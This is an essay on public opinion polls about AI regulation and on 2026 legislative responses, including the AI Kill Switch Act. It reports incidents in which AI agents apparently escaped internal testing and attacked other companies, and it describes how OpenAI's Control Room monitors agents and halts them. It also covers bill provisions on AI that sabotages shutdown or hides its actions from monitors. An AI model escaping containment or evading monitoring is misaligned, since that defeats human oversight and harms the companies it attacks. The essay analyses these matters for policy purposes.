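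Even a belief that chatbots have minds would not have helped the airline much, because employees have minds and employers still have to pay for many of the mistakes they make at work. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a court could treat an AI system like an employee or a defective product, and that either comparison can put the AI's whole share of the fault on the company.

The ruling, however, is a poor guide to the break-ins of 2026. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its information was wrong, and that he suffered a loss by reasonably relying on it. Hugging Face did not rely on anything OpenAI's agents told it. A company that suffers a break-in would need a different legal argument, perhaps that the developer set up its tests carelessly.

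### Confidence in companies and governments

Most Americans have little confidence in either the companies that make AI or the government that might regulate it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in which 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The share with little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59% in both years. Low confidence is not quite the same as distrust, since someone might think regulators are honest but too slow.

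The overall figures hide large movements in opposite directions. Each party in the table includes independents who lean toward it.

| Little or no confidence in | Party | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| | Democrats | 59% | 65% |

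The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, which is the obvious explanation for the change in attitudes to government. Views of companies have also split by party. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026. A change in people's ideas about chatbots seems unlikely to have produced this pattern, unless those ideas also changed in opposite directions in the two parties.

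Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% of US adults trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. The question covered every business that uses AI, so respondents could have had an employer or a bank in mind rather than OpenAI. Worries about work may partly explain the decline, since 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, up from 73% a year earlier.

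### Did the break-ins reduce trust?

Pollsters measured this loss of trust before the summer's incidents became public, so the incidents can't have caused it. According to Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, 2026, and OpenAI revealed on July 21 that its models were behind it. Pew collected its figures on confidence in February and published them in June. Gallup (2026) interviewed people from May 4 to 11, but Semafor reported the results on July 29, when a reader could have taken them for a reaction to the news.

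Opinion was already getting worse on several measures. According to *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025. In Britain, the national statistics office (ONS) found that the share of adults who disagreed that AI would benefit them rose from 20% in August 2025 to 27% in June 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) found a smaller change in the United States, where the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 50% to 52% in the year to late June.

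Surveys taken after the disclosures don't show a change either. Quinnipiac's September poll found widespread distrust of AI company leaders, but a single poll can't establish whether trust had fallen. In Britain, YouGov found in December 2025 that only 18% trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions. Its August questions were about blame and safeguards, so the two surveys can't be compared.

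We know of no survey that isolates the effect of the incidents, so we can't attribute any fall in trust to them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) nearly provides a baseline. It asked Americans many of the same questions in two waves, and the second ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI's disclosure. A third wave could show whether opinion changed afterward. To link a change to the break-ins, researchers would also need to ask who had heard of them and compare how those people's answers changed with how everyone else's did.

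## Which rules the public asks for, and whether beliefs about AI explain them

Most Americans already wanted more AI regulation before they learned of the summer's break-ins. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 US adults whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. Sixty-eight percent said too little, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. In the spring, 65% had said too little, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, according to the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). The increase since then is small enough to be due to chance.

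Someone who thinks the government has done too little could want almost any law. Four other surveys asked about particular rules:

- Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 adults in September 2026 by AP-NORC, a polling center that recruits its panel by random sampling.
- Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. The sample was not random, but the researchers weighted it to match the population.
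- The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters from online volunteer panels in June 2026.
- The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents a survey of 2,000 adults in fall 2025. Both institutes campaign for regulation.

| Demand | What people responded to | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | the government making it a priority to keep AI under human control | about 80% called it extremely or very important | Labow |
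| Off switch | a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems | 86% agreed, 6% disagreed | AI Policy Institute |
| Testing | mandatory safety testing before release | 71% in favor, 13% against | AI Policy Institute |
| A human decision | AI having the final say on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority | under 10% would allow it without human supervision | Rutgers |
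| Disclosure | employers disclosing when AI evaluates workers or applicants | 76% in favor, under 6% against | Rutgers |
| Pause | an immediate pause in advanced AI until someone proves it safe | 64% in favor | Future of Life Institute |
| Ban | never developing superhuman AI | 30% chose this | Future of Life Institute |

Liability belongs on the list too, since most Britons wanted AI companies to pay for the damage their systems cause.

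People want a human involved even where they accept AI. In the Rutgers survey, 34% would let AI assist with hiring decisions without making the final one. But for each of the five kinds of decision in the survey, between 45% and 54% wanted no AI at all. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked people how they would want their medical scans read if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. Eighty-one percent wanted both AI and a human to read them, 14% wanted only a human and 3% wanted only AI.

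In AP-NORC's poll, 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Only a minority in these surveys support a permanent ban, and the size of that minority depends on which other options people were given.

### How the options affect the majority

The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between three policies, presented two at a time. The first was mandatory standards requiring companies to prevent their most advanced models from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. The second was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The third was no regulation, with users responsible for any illegal activity.

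| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

In this poll, 63% of voters prefer a ban when the alternative is no regulation, but 21% do when standards are also an option. These results are consistent because most voters like standards best and no regulation least, with a ban in between. The institute reads the 63% as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition. Support for a ban on local data centers also depended on the alternative. It was 57% when the alternative had no AI rules and 38% when it had some.

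The 78% support for standards is also partly because the alternative, no regulation, is unpopular. Few people favor it in any poll, and Fox News found that only about one voter in ten did. Rutgers offered a more attractive alternative, minimal regulation "to promote innovation", which 25% chose, while 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks. Opponents of a bill usually argue for lighter rules, so the Rutgers figures are probably a better guide to how opinion would divide at the start of a political fight.

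Questions about pace have similar problems. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, while 23% wanted speed even if it led to mistakes. Hardly anyone likes mistakes, so the wording made caution easy to choose. Offering a "not sure" option also changes the results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "about right", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". AP-NORC's result for "too fast" was almost the same, but about a quarter chose "about right" and 8% "too slow", and almost nobody was unsure. The polls were seven months apart, so opinion may have changed, but some people who answer "about right" in one poll would probably answer "not sure" in another.

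Even a small difference in the answer options can shift a poll result. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI "or not", and 74% thought it wasn't. When Annenberg asked a three-option question at about the same time, 65% gave the equivalent answer.

Support can also fall when a question includes a drawback. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* describes a survey of 2,036 people by Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. Support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it required the United States to cede control. The AI Policy Institute found 55% in favor of coordinating standards with allies. Voters split 51% to 49% when Fox News (2026) offered acting independently as the alternative. Not every drawback has this effect. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group that favors regulation,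 cites a Gallup survey in which 80% would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

Sponsors can influence poll results through the options they offer and how they summarize the answers. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". That 5% chose developing the technology "as quickly as possible". Others chose development through normal business processes, which sounds at least as much like the status quo, and the two groups together made up about 17% of respondents. Before answering the questions about superhuman AI, participants read that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which may have made caution more appealing.

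The institute's respondents could support more than one approach. Seventy-three percent favored slow, heavily regulated development and 64% favored an immediate pause, so at least 37% favored both. A person could want a pause first and strict rules afterward, but quoting only one of these figures makes the public seem more decided than it is.

But Annenberg, Rutgers and Quinnipiac, which don't campaign for AI laws, also found majorities for regulation, so sponsorship alone doesn't account for the demand. The campaigners' polls are less reliable evidence of how large the majority is and which laws it would accept.

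### Daily users are a poor test

If people want regulation because they misunderstand AI, those who understand it better should want different rules, or fewer. Comparing users with everyone else is an imperfect test of this. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little, compared with 70% of light users and 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Even if the whole gap arose because heavy use corrected misconceptions, giving everyone the heavy users' views would only lower the overall figure from 68% to 63%.

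But using AI often doesn't seem to correct misconceptions about it. In Searchlight's survey, regular users were no more likely than other people to know how a chatbot produces an answer. Rutgers asked respondents to mark 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate. Daily users got 49% right and the whole sample got 48%, about what they would get by guessing if everyone had to choose one or the other. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all respondents.

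Heavy users are also more optimistic about AI. In the summer survey, 29% of them thought it would have a positive effect on the country, compared with 9% of non-users. That optimism could explain their slightly weaker demand for regulation, even without any difference in knowledge. But optimists can still want regulation. In Annenberg's spring survey, 43% of those who expected a very positive effect thought the government had done too little.

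### What tested knowledge predicts

A better test needs a quiz and a question about regulation in the same survey. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, gave both to 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". The overall average was 5.3, and country averages ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China.

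People who correctly answered all three factual questions about AI supported regulation more, even after adjusting for age, education, income, ideology, perceived risk and other factors. If ignorance drove the demand for regulation, one would expect them to support it less.

The quiz was very short, however, and its correct answers were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes. Someone can know these from the news and still think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. Careless respondents could also have produced part of the result. About 39% failed a demanding attention check, and people who click through a survey without reading tend to fail quizzes and may give middling answers about regulation. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

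In their main experiment, each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals whose features varied at random. A proposal was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen if it strengthened people's safety rather than technological innovation. That was roughly four times the effect of either having governments instead of companies write the rules or regulating internationally instead of nationally. The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as risky or its consequences as unpredictable.

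One result slightly supports the misconception explanation. People with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety by a smaller margin than others did. If they understand AI better, knowledge may weaken the demand for safety. But they may also expect to gain more from innovation, and they preferred more strongly than others that governments, rather than technology firms, write the rules.

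The Future of Life Institute's survey includes a longer quiz of 16 questions about what AI can already do. The table shows the share of respondents who thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only after someone confirms that it is safe and controllable.

| Quiz score | Share of respondents | Wanted no superhuman AI, or none until it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 12–16 correct | 24% | 72% |
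| 8–11 correct | 61% | 64% |
| 0–7 correct | 15% | 49% |

The institute concludes that people who know more about AI's capabilities want stronger regulation, but its knowledge score partly measures alarm. The score counts it as correct to believe that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. Experiments support both beliefs, but people who hold them have an obvious reason for caution. High scorers were also older, as were people who opposed development under current conditions. Low scorers often seemed to have weaker opinions in general. For example, only 68% of them considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 91% of high scorers.

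The corresponding figures for expert-level AI, a less powerful kind, appear to contain an error. The report puts opposition to developing it under current conditions at 71% among high scorers, but that group's answers then add up to 109%. A figure of about 61% would fit both the group's total and the overall result of 57%. With that correction, high scorers would be only slightly more likely to oppose development than the middle group (58%), but still much more likely than low scorers (45%).

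Claiming expertise and scoring well were related to policy views in different ways. Unrestricted development appealed to 46% of people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, compared with 39% of daily users and 39% of low scorers. Given the Rutgers results, some of these self-described experts probably know less than they think. Support was highest, at 52%, among people who said they worked in AI or machine learning. They presumably know something about AI, so their answers count against the idea that knowledge always leads to caution. But they also earn their living from it, and there can't have been many of them in a survey of 2,000 adults.

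Neither quiz covered how a chatbot produces a reply, where its personality comes from or what its safeguards are. The two surveys make it less likely that general ignorance about AI creates the demand for regulation, but they don't show whether a misconception about one of these topics affects it. Searchlight's data on attitudes and understanding might allow a first attempt at an answer.

### Beliefs about AI minds and support for bans

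Support for a ban on sentient AI should depend more than support for other policies on what people believe about AI minds. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 57.7% of Americans supported such a ban in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and that support had grown significantly by 2023. Americans also saw more mind in AI over those years, so the two changes may be connected.

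*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) tested whether beliefs about AI affect support for regulation, using four experiments with 2,702 US adults. Participants read about Corion, a fictional AI assistant. In one version, Corion turned itself on when a cool breeze came in, then decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. In another, the breeze gave Corion intense pleasure. Other participants read that Corion could not act independently or could not feel anything. Everyone then rated their support for bans on advanced AI, including sentient AI.

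The stories greatly changed what people believed about Corion. In the first experiment, people who read that it was autonomous rated its autonomy at 75 out of 100 on average, compared with 12 among the rest. But the stories did little to change policy views. Autonomy had no significant effect on support for bans in any of the three experiments that varied it. Sentience increased support in the second experiment (256 people), reduced it in the third (741) and had no effect in the fourth (1,451). Any real effect of sentience is probably small.

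Autonomy made people see AI as more harmful in all three experiments but didn't measurably increase their support for bans, even though people who saw more harm supported bans more (correlations of 0.45 to 0.58). The effect on perceived harm was probably too weak to produce a detectable change in support. In the fourth experiment, it was only about 0.11 standard deviations. Even if perceived harm raised support for bans as strongly as the correlation of 0.58 suggests, support would have risen by 0.11 × 0.58, or about 0.06 standard deviations. An experiment with 1,451 people would usually miss an effect that small.

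So fear of AI may still make people want bans. The experiments show that persuading people that one AI acts on its own, or has feelings, doesn't immediately make them support bans. Pauketat and colleagues asked only about bans, and about AI in general rather than Corion, so the effect on support for testing or disclosure is unknown.

### Error, distrust or judgment

People can ask for the same rule because they hold a mistaken belief about AI, because they distrust the companies, or because they have made a sensible judgment about risk that doesn't require a correct theory of how AI works. Two of AP-NORC's respondents show how hard these reasons are to tell apart. The Associated Press interviewed both for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up the Terminator films, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody".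 But his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job, and that worry doesn't require a false belief about robots. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, objected to letting companies "do whatever they want".

Many people share Stewart's distrust. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of adults thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they were trying to replace human workers. Distrust helps explain who people want to set the rules. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 62% preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. Fathom's respondents trusted independent experts and nonprofits to set guardrails more than they trusted politicians or technology companies.

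Distrust explains less about whether people want regulation at all. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. By August 2026, according to Rutgers, 56% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, yet 57% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats wanted strict regulation. The parties were 12 points apart on confidence but only five apart on strict regulation. Many people also want help from a government they don't trust. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

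Lundgren and Tallberg's analysis could understate the role of distrust, however, because it also adjusted for perceived risk. If someone thinks AI is dangerous because they think the companies are reckless, their support for regulation would count as an effect of perceived risk, even though distrust came first. The analysis could also hide the role of mistaken beliefs, for example if someone sees AI as risky because they imagine that it hates its makers. The survey shows only that people who see more risk want more regulation, not why they see more risk.

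Much of the demand for regulation doesn't depend on beliefs about how AI works. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, about 73% wanted AI regulation to resemble that for pharmaceuticals. Few patients can explain how a drug works in the body, but they can reasonably want a regulator to test it before anyone sells it. Quinnipiac asked about medical scans on the stipulation that the AI was more accurate, so wanting a person to help read them doesn't depend on a mistake about accuracy. A second reader might catch different errors, and a patient may want someone who can answer questions and take responsibility.

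People also make distinctions that a general fear of AI wouldn't explain. They object less when AI assists with a hiring decision than when it makes one, and many stop opposing data centers when rules come with them. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) cites studies in which support for regulation tended to rise when people learned about specific risks, such as misuse in surveillance. These findings don't prove that the public's judgment is sound, because people can exaggerate a risk without holding any theory of how AI works, and they can underestimate a rule's drawbacks.

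On present evidence, misconceptions about how AI works are unlikely to be the main reason Americans want it regulated. The two surveys that tested knowledge found evidence against this explanation, though both have flaws, and the experiments on AI minds found little effect on policy views. Researchers could separate the possible explanations by randomly assigning people to learn how a chatbot works, how AI companies have behaved, or what happened in the 2026 incidents, then asking them about particular rules and their drawbacks.

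Misconceptions may affect the form a rule takes more than whether people want one. The 86% who want an off switch don't need to know how a model works to see the use of being able to stop it. But someone who pictures AI as one machine with a plug may expect a single switch to be enough. The AI Policy Institute didn't specify a mechanism in its question, and its report lists several, from controlling the supply of chips to revoking access to a model or cutting the power to a data center. A company can shut down a model that runs only on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published.

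## Where mistaken pictures of AI enter legislation

Members of Congress soon cited the AI Policy Institute's finding that 86% of voters want an off switch for powerful AI. On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). In their press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they claimed that the 86% supported "this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability", although the poll had not specified a mechanism. They also warned that an OpenAI model had gone "rogue".

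A legislator can talk about rogue AI and still write a sensible rule, and a dry, technical rule can rest on a mistake. To show that a mistaken picture of AI has distorted a law, one would have to establish four things:

- The rule depends on an assumption about how AI works.
- The assumption is wrong.
- Correcting it would change the rule.
- The drafters held the mistaken belief, and it influenced what they wrote.

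The influence of misconceptions on a law's drafting is usually the hardest to establish. A gap in a law can come from haste, lobbying or compromise as easily as from a misconception, and readers can rarely tell which from the finished text. Findings clauses, in which legislators state why they are acting, can provide better evidence, as can sponsors' statements and changes between drafts.

### Shutdown duties in California and Europe

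The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have required an off switch for AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before starting to train one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month.

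The bill's definition of a full shutdown accounted for a model existing in many copies, although the shutdown requirement could suggest that the drafters pictured AI as one machine with a plug. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, along with any copies and modified versions "controlled by a developer". A company that had published its weights would not have had to switch off copies on other people's computers. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. A California Assembly committee analysis describes a similar duty for operators of large computing clusters, who would have had to be able to shut down resources used to train an advanced model.

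SB 1047 also avoided the question of whether AI has a mind. One kind of "critical harm" in the bill was mass casualties or $500 million in damage caused by a model acting with little human oversight. This harm counted only if the same conduct by a human would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A court would have had to imagine a person behaving as the model did, which might be difficult, but would not have had to decide what the model wanted.

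The findings clause of SB 1047 mostly concerns people misusing AI. It warns that future AI could "be used to create novel threats", including biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Nothing in it suggests that legislators were thinking of a machine rebellion. The shutdown duty was based on the correct assumption that a developer can stop the systems it runs, so this part of the bill was not distorted by the test's definition.

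The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button "or a similar procedure", according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026. High-risk systems include some used in hiring and lending. The requirement applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the system must come to a halt in a safe state. The safe-state condition is sensible because abruptly switching off software that helps run a water supply, for example, could be more dangerous than leaving it on.

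Article 14 is also meant to keep people from trusting AI too much. Overseers must be able to detect malfunctions and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. These provisions don't depend on picturing AI as a creature that might break loose. They don't yet apply to high-risk systems, because a July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month.

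The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals more directly with loss of control, which it describes as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition applies whether or not the model has desires. The code does list possible causes that sound like motives, such as power-seeking. But its signatories agree to assess and reduce a risk, which they can do without believing that their models want power. The wording doesn't show that the code's drafters held that belief either.

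### How OpenAI halts a job

The ability to halt a model can be built into the infrastructure it runs on. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping the company's research models, which can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This is a reason not to dismiss all these provisions as fantasies, as some people might on the theory that nobody could stop a sufficiently advanced AI.

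凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, describes how the system stops an agent. An agent must keep requesting model output to continue working. Monitoring models read its reasoning and actions, and can raise an alarm or pause a job themselves. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. When the job next requests output, the software that runs the model refuses if the job no longer has permission. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because that software keeps a temporary record of earlier permissions.

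The system also rejects requests if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it. An agent that disabled it should therefore halt itself and every other job that relies on Control Room. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, but OpenAI's services for customers have separate arrangements.

Stopping a model does not undo what it has already done. Cutting off Claude Mythos 5, for example, would not have uninstalled the malicious package it had published. A halt also might not stop an ordinary program that an agent had left running on someone else's computer, or a copy of a model's weights that had left the company.

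Someone also has to notice the problem. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), an opinion piece on Lieu's website, OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. That is about 10,000 times as long as Control Room needs. Detecting the attack and deciding how to respond therefore took the most time, and a faster switch alone would have helped little. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) accordingly combines blocking safeguards with isolated test environments, alignment tests and monitoring.

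### The AI Kill Switch Act

The provisions of the AI Kill Switch Act fit the way companies run AI, although its name suggests a single switch. AI companies would need to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or returning to an earlier version. A shutdown order would not destroy the model, because the company would have to preserve its weights.

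However, the bill doesn't list monitoring among the capabilities a company must maintain. Companies would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, but without monitoring, even a company with an excellent switch might not know when to use it.

The department could issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident". There are four kinds:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
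- it behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- humans lose control of it, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out that the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test, so it might not justify a shutdown order under the bill.

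A lawyer could argue that the government's emergency power would apply to what OpenAI's agents did. The bill excludes red-teaming, which it defines as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it. If that phrase covers everything that follows from a test, a company's models could attack computers across the internet during an evaluation without triggering the emergency power.

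The exclusion has a good purpose, which is to avoid discouraging tests. Developers need to test whether a model will resist shutdown or hide its actions by giving it opportunities to do so. If every bad result counted as an incident, companies would have a reason to run fewer of these tests. Congress could keep protecting them and still cover the summer's break-ins by excluding only behavior that stays inside the test environment.

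The definition of losing control has a less obvious gap. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) summarizes it as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. The bill's definition is narrower because it requires the model to be pursuing an unintended *goal*. Anthropic's investigation found that Mythos 5 had no goal beyond its assigned exercise. If a model behaved as recklessly outside a test, its developer could argue that it had only pursued its assigned goal too eagerly. The government could reply that breaking into a real company was itself an unintended goal, and the bill gives disobedience in a high-stakes setting as an example of losing control.

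Of these measures, the bill comes closest to writing the popular picture of rogue AI into a legal definition. It treats loss of control as a matter of a system having its own aims. The popular picture is unreliable about motive, and a definition based on unauthorized actions would cover more cases. The phrase "capability, intention, or action" also implies that AI has intentions, but this matters less because a hidden action would be enough.

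The evidence doesn't show that a belief about rogue AI led to this wording. The posted draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). Lieu's remarks about a rogue model that had "escaped its guardrails" came after the draft, so they can't show what the drafters were thinking.

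Lieu also seems to know more about AI than the language of cages and escapes suggests. He studied computer science, and in an interview quoted in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), he specified that "closed-weight models", which a developer can shut down, were already hacking other companies.

The sponsors' claims about the bill are easier to fault than their understanding of AI. In their press release, they say the bill addresses the problems caused by two incidents, the attack on Hugging Face and the release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The first happened in a test. In the second, the government was worried about what people could do with a powerful model, and such misuse doesn't clearly fit any of the bill's four kinds of covered incident. The government therefore probably could not have used the bill's emergency power in either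 case.

The bill also covers only systems that would take more than $100 million of computing to train, and only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. This assumes that danger rises with cost and revenue, which is only roughly true. If each model counts as a separate technology, a model released in January would have earned nothing the year before, and could be out of date before the law applied to it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's older safety framework, unlike its plan for complying with the EU's AI Act, does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power.

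But thresholds are easy to check and spare small companies, and the bill requires the department to consider the burden on small businesses when it updates the thresholds each year. These reasons explain the thresholds better than a belief that cheap models are harmless.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

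### Rules that begin at release

Other responses to the summer's incidents also concern testing. Reuters reports that six members of the House proposed requiring independent security audits of the most powerful models, with auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. Senator Mark Warner had already proposed that companies submit their strongest models to the National Security Agency before releasing them. He called the OpenAI incident "precisely why" the government needs to be involved in testing.

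A check before public release might still come too late, because OpenAI's agents broke out during the company's own testing. Warner seemed to recognize this, since he also wanted the government to have visibility throughout the process. The check's usefulness would depend largely on when the agency got access and whether it oversaw the company's tests or only ran its own.

Earlier that summer, the Commerce Department had used export controls to temporarily block access to Anthropic's new models, which were already available, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu and Moran called this an awkward use of an export law. The government could therefore interrupt a service without a kill switch law, though export law may not be a good tool for doing so.

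Members of Congress also disagree about how much states should be allowed to regulate AI. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Under a summary that one of the bill's sponsors published in November, states could instead keep stricter laws. This dispute is about who should regulate AI, and people could take either side with the same understanding of the technology.

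In Europe, the dispute is about whether the law already covers such tests. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models, and that some lawyers thought the research exemption applied to such testing. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

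The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI had planned a trial on Hugging Face, though one could argue that the test entered real-world conditions once the agents reached other companies' computers. The Commission would have a stronger case if the model was already on the market, because the exemption covers only what happens before then. Other laws, such as those against hacking, may apply in either case.

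The exemption for AI before release probably comes from ordinary product regulation. According to Article 1 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the Act's purpose is to improve the functioning of the internal market. Rules of that kind usually apply when a product goes on sale, and exempting research lets universities and companies experiment without first proving that they comply. Legislators could have chosen this approach without believing that AI in a laboratory is harmless. The exemption still fits poorly with AI that can cause harm during development, and correcting the assumption that harm begins only after release would change the rule.

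### Laws against AI personhood

In 2022, Idaho passed a law that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. Utah passed a longer version in 2024. Its list includes AI, bodies of water, land, plants and the weather.

These laws deny legal personhood to lakes as well as AI, which suggests a broader concern than people mistaking chatbots for persons. Campaigners in several countries have sought legal rights for rivers and animals, and legislators may have been responding mainly to those campaigns, with AI as one more item on the list. The wording alone is not enough to establish what the legislators believed about AI.

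The best argument for banning AI personhood is that a ban can settle who is liable, whatever AI turns out to be. Legal personhood is separate from consciousness, since corporations are legal persons without feelings and a conscious being could lack legal personhood. A ban could stop a company from arguing that its chatbot is responsible for its own mistakes, an argument that a tribunal attributed to Air Canada. But denying personhood to an AI doesn't by itself make the company liable. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, some mock jurors who learned that an AI could not be at fault shifted its share of the blame to the user or the victim.

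Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, forbid them to marry, own property or run a company, and hold people and companies responsible for the harm AI causes. Unlike the Idaho and Utah laws, the bill makes an explicit claim about what AI is. Some philosophers and scientists would say nobody knows whether that claim is true of every future system.

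The bill doesn't depend much on its disputable belief that AI isn't conscious. Even if that belief were false, the liability rules could stay the same, because a legislature could also hold companies responsible for conscious software. A rule about the treatment of AI might have to change, but that isn't the bill's main subject. The marriage ban would prevent a practical problem, such as someone claiming that an AI spouse could make medical decisions for them, though it may also look like a response to people who fall in love with chatbots.

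### Chatbots that seem human

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. If a reasonable person could mistake such a chatbot for a human, its operator must tell users that it is artificial. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts.

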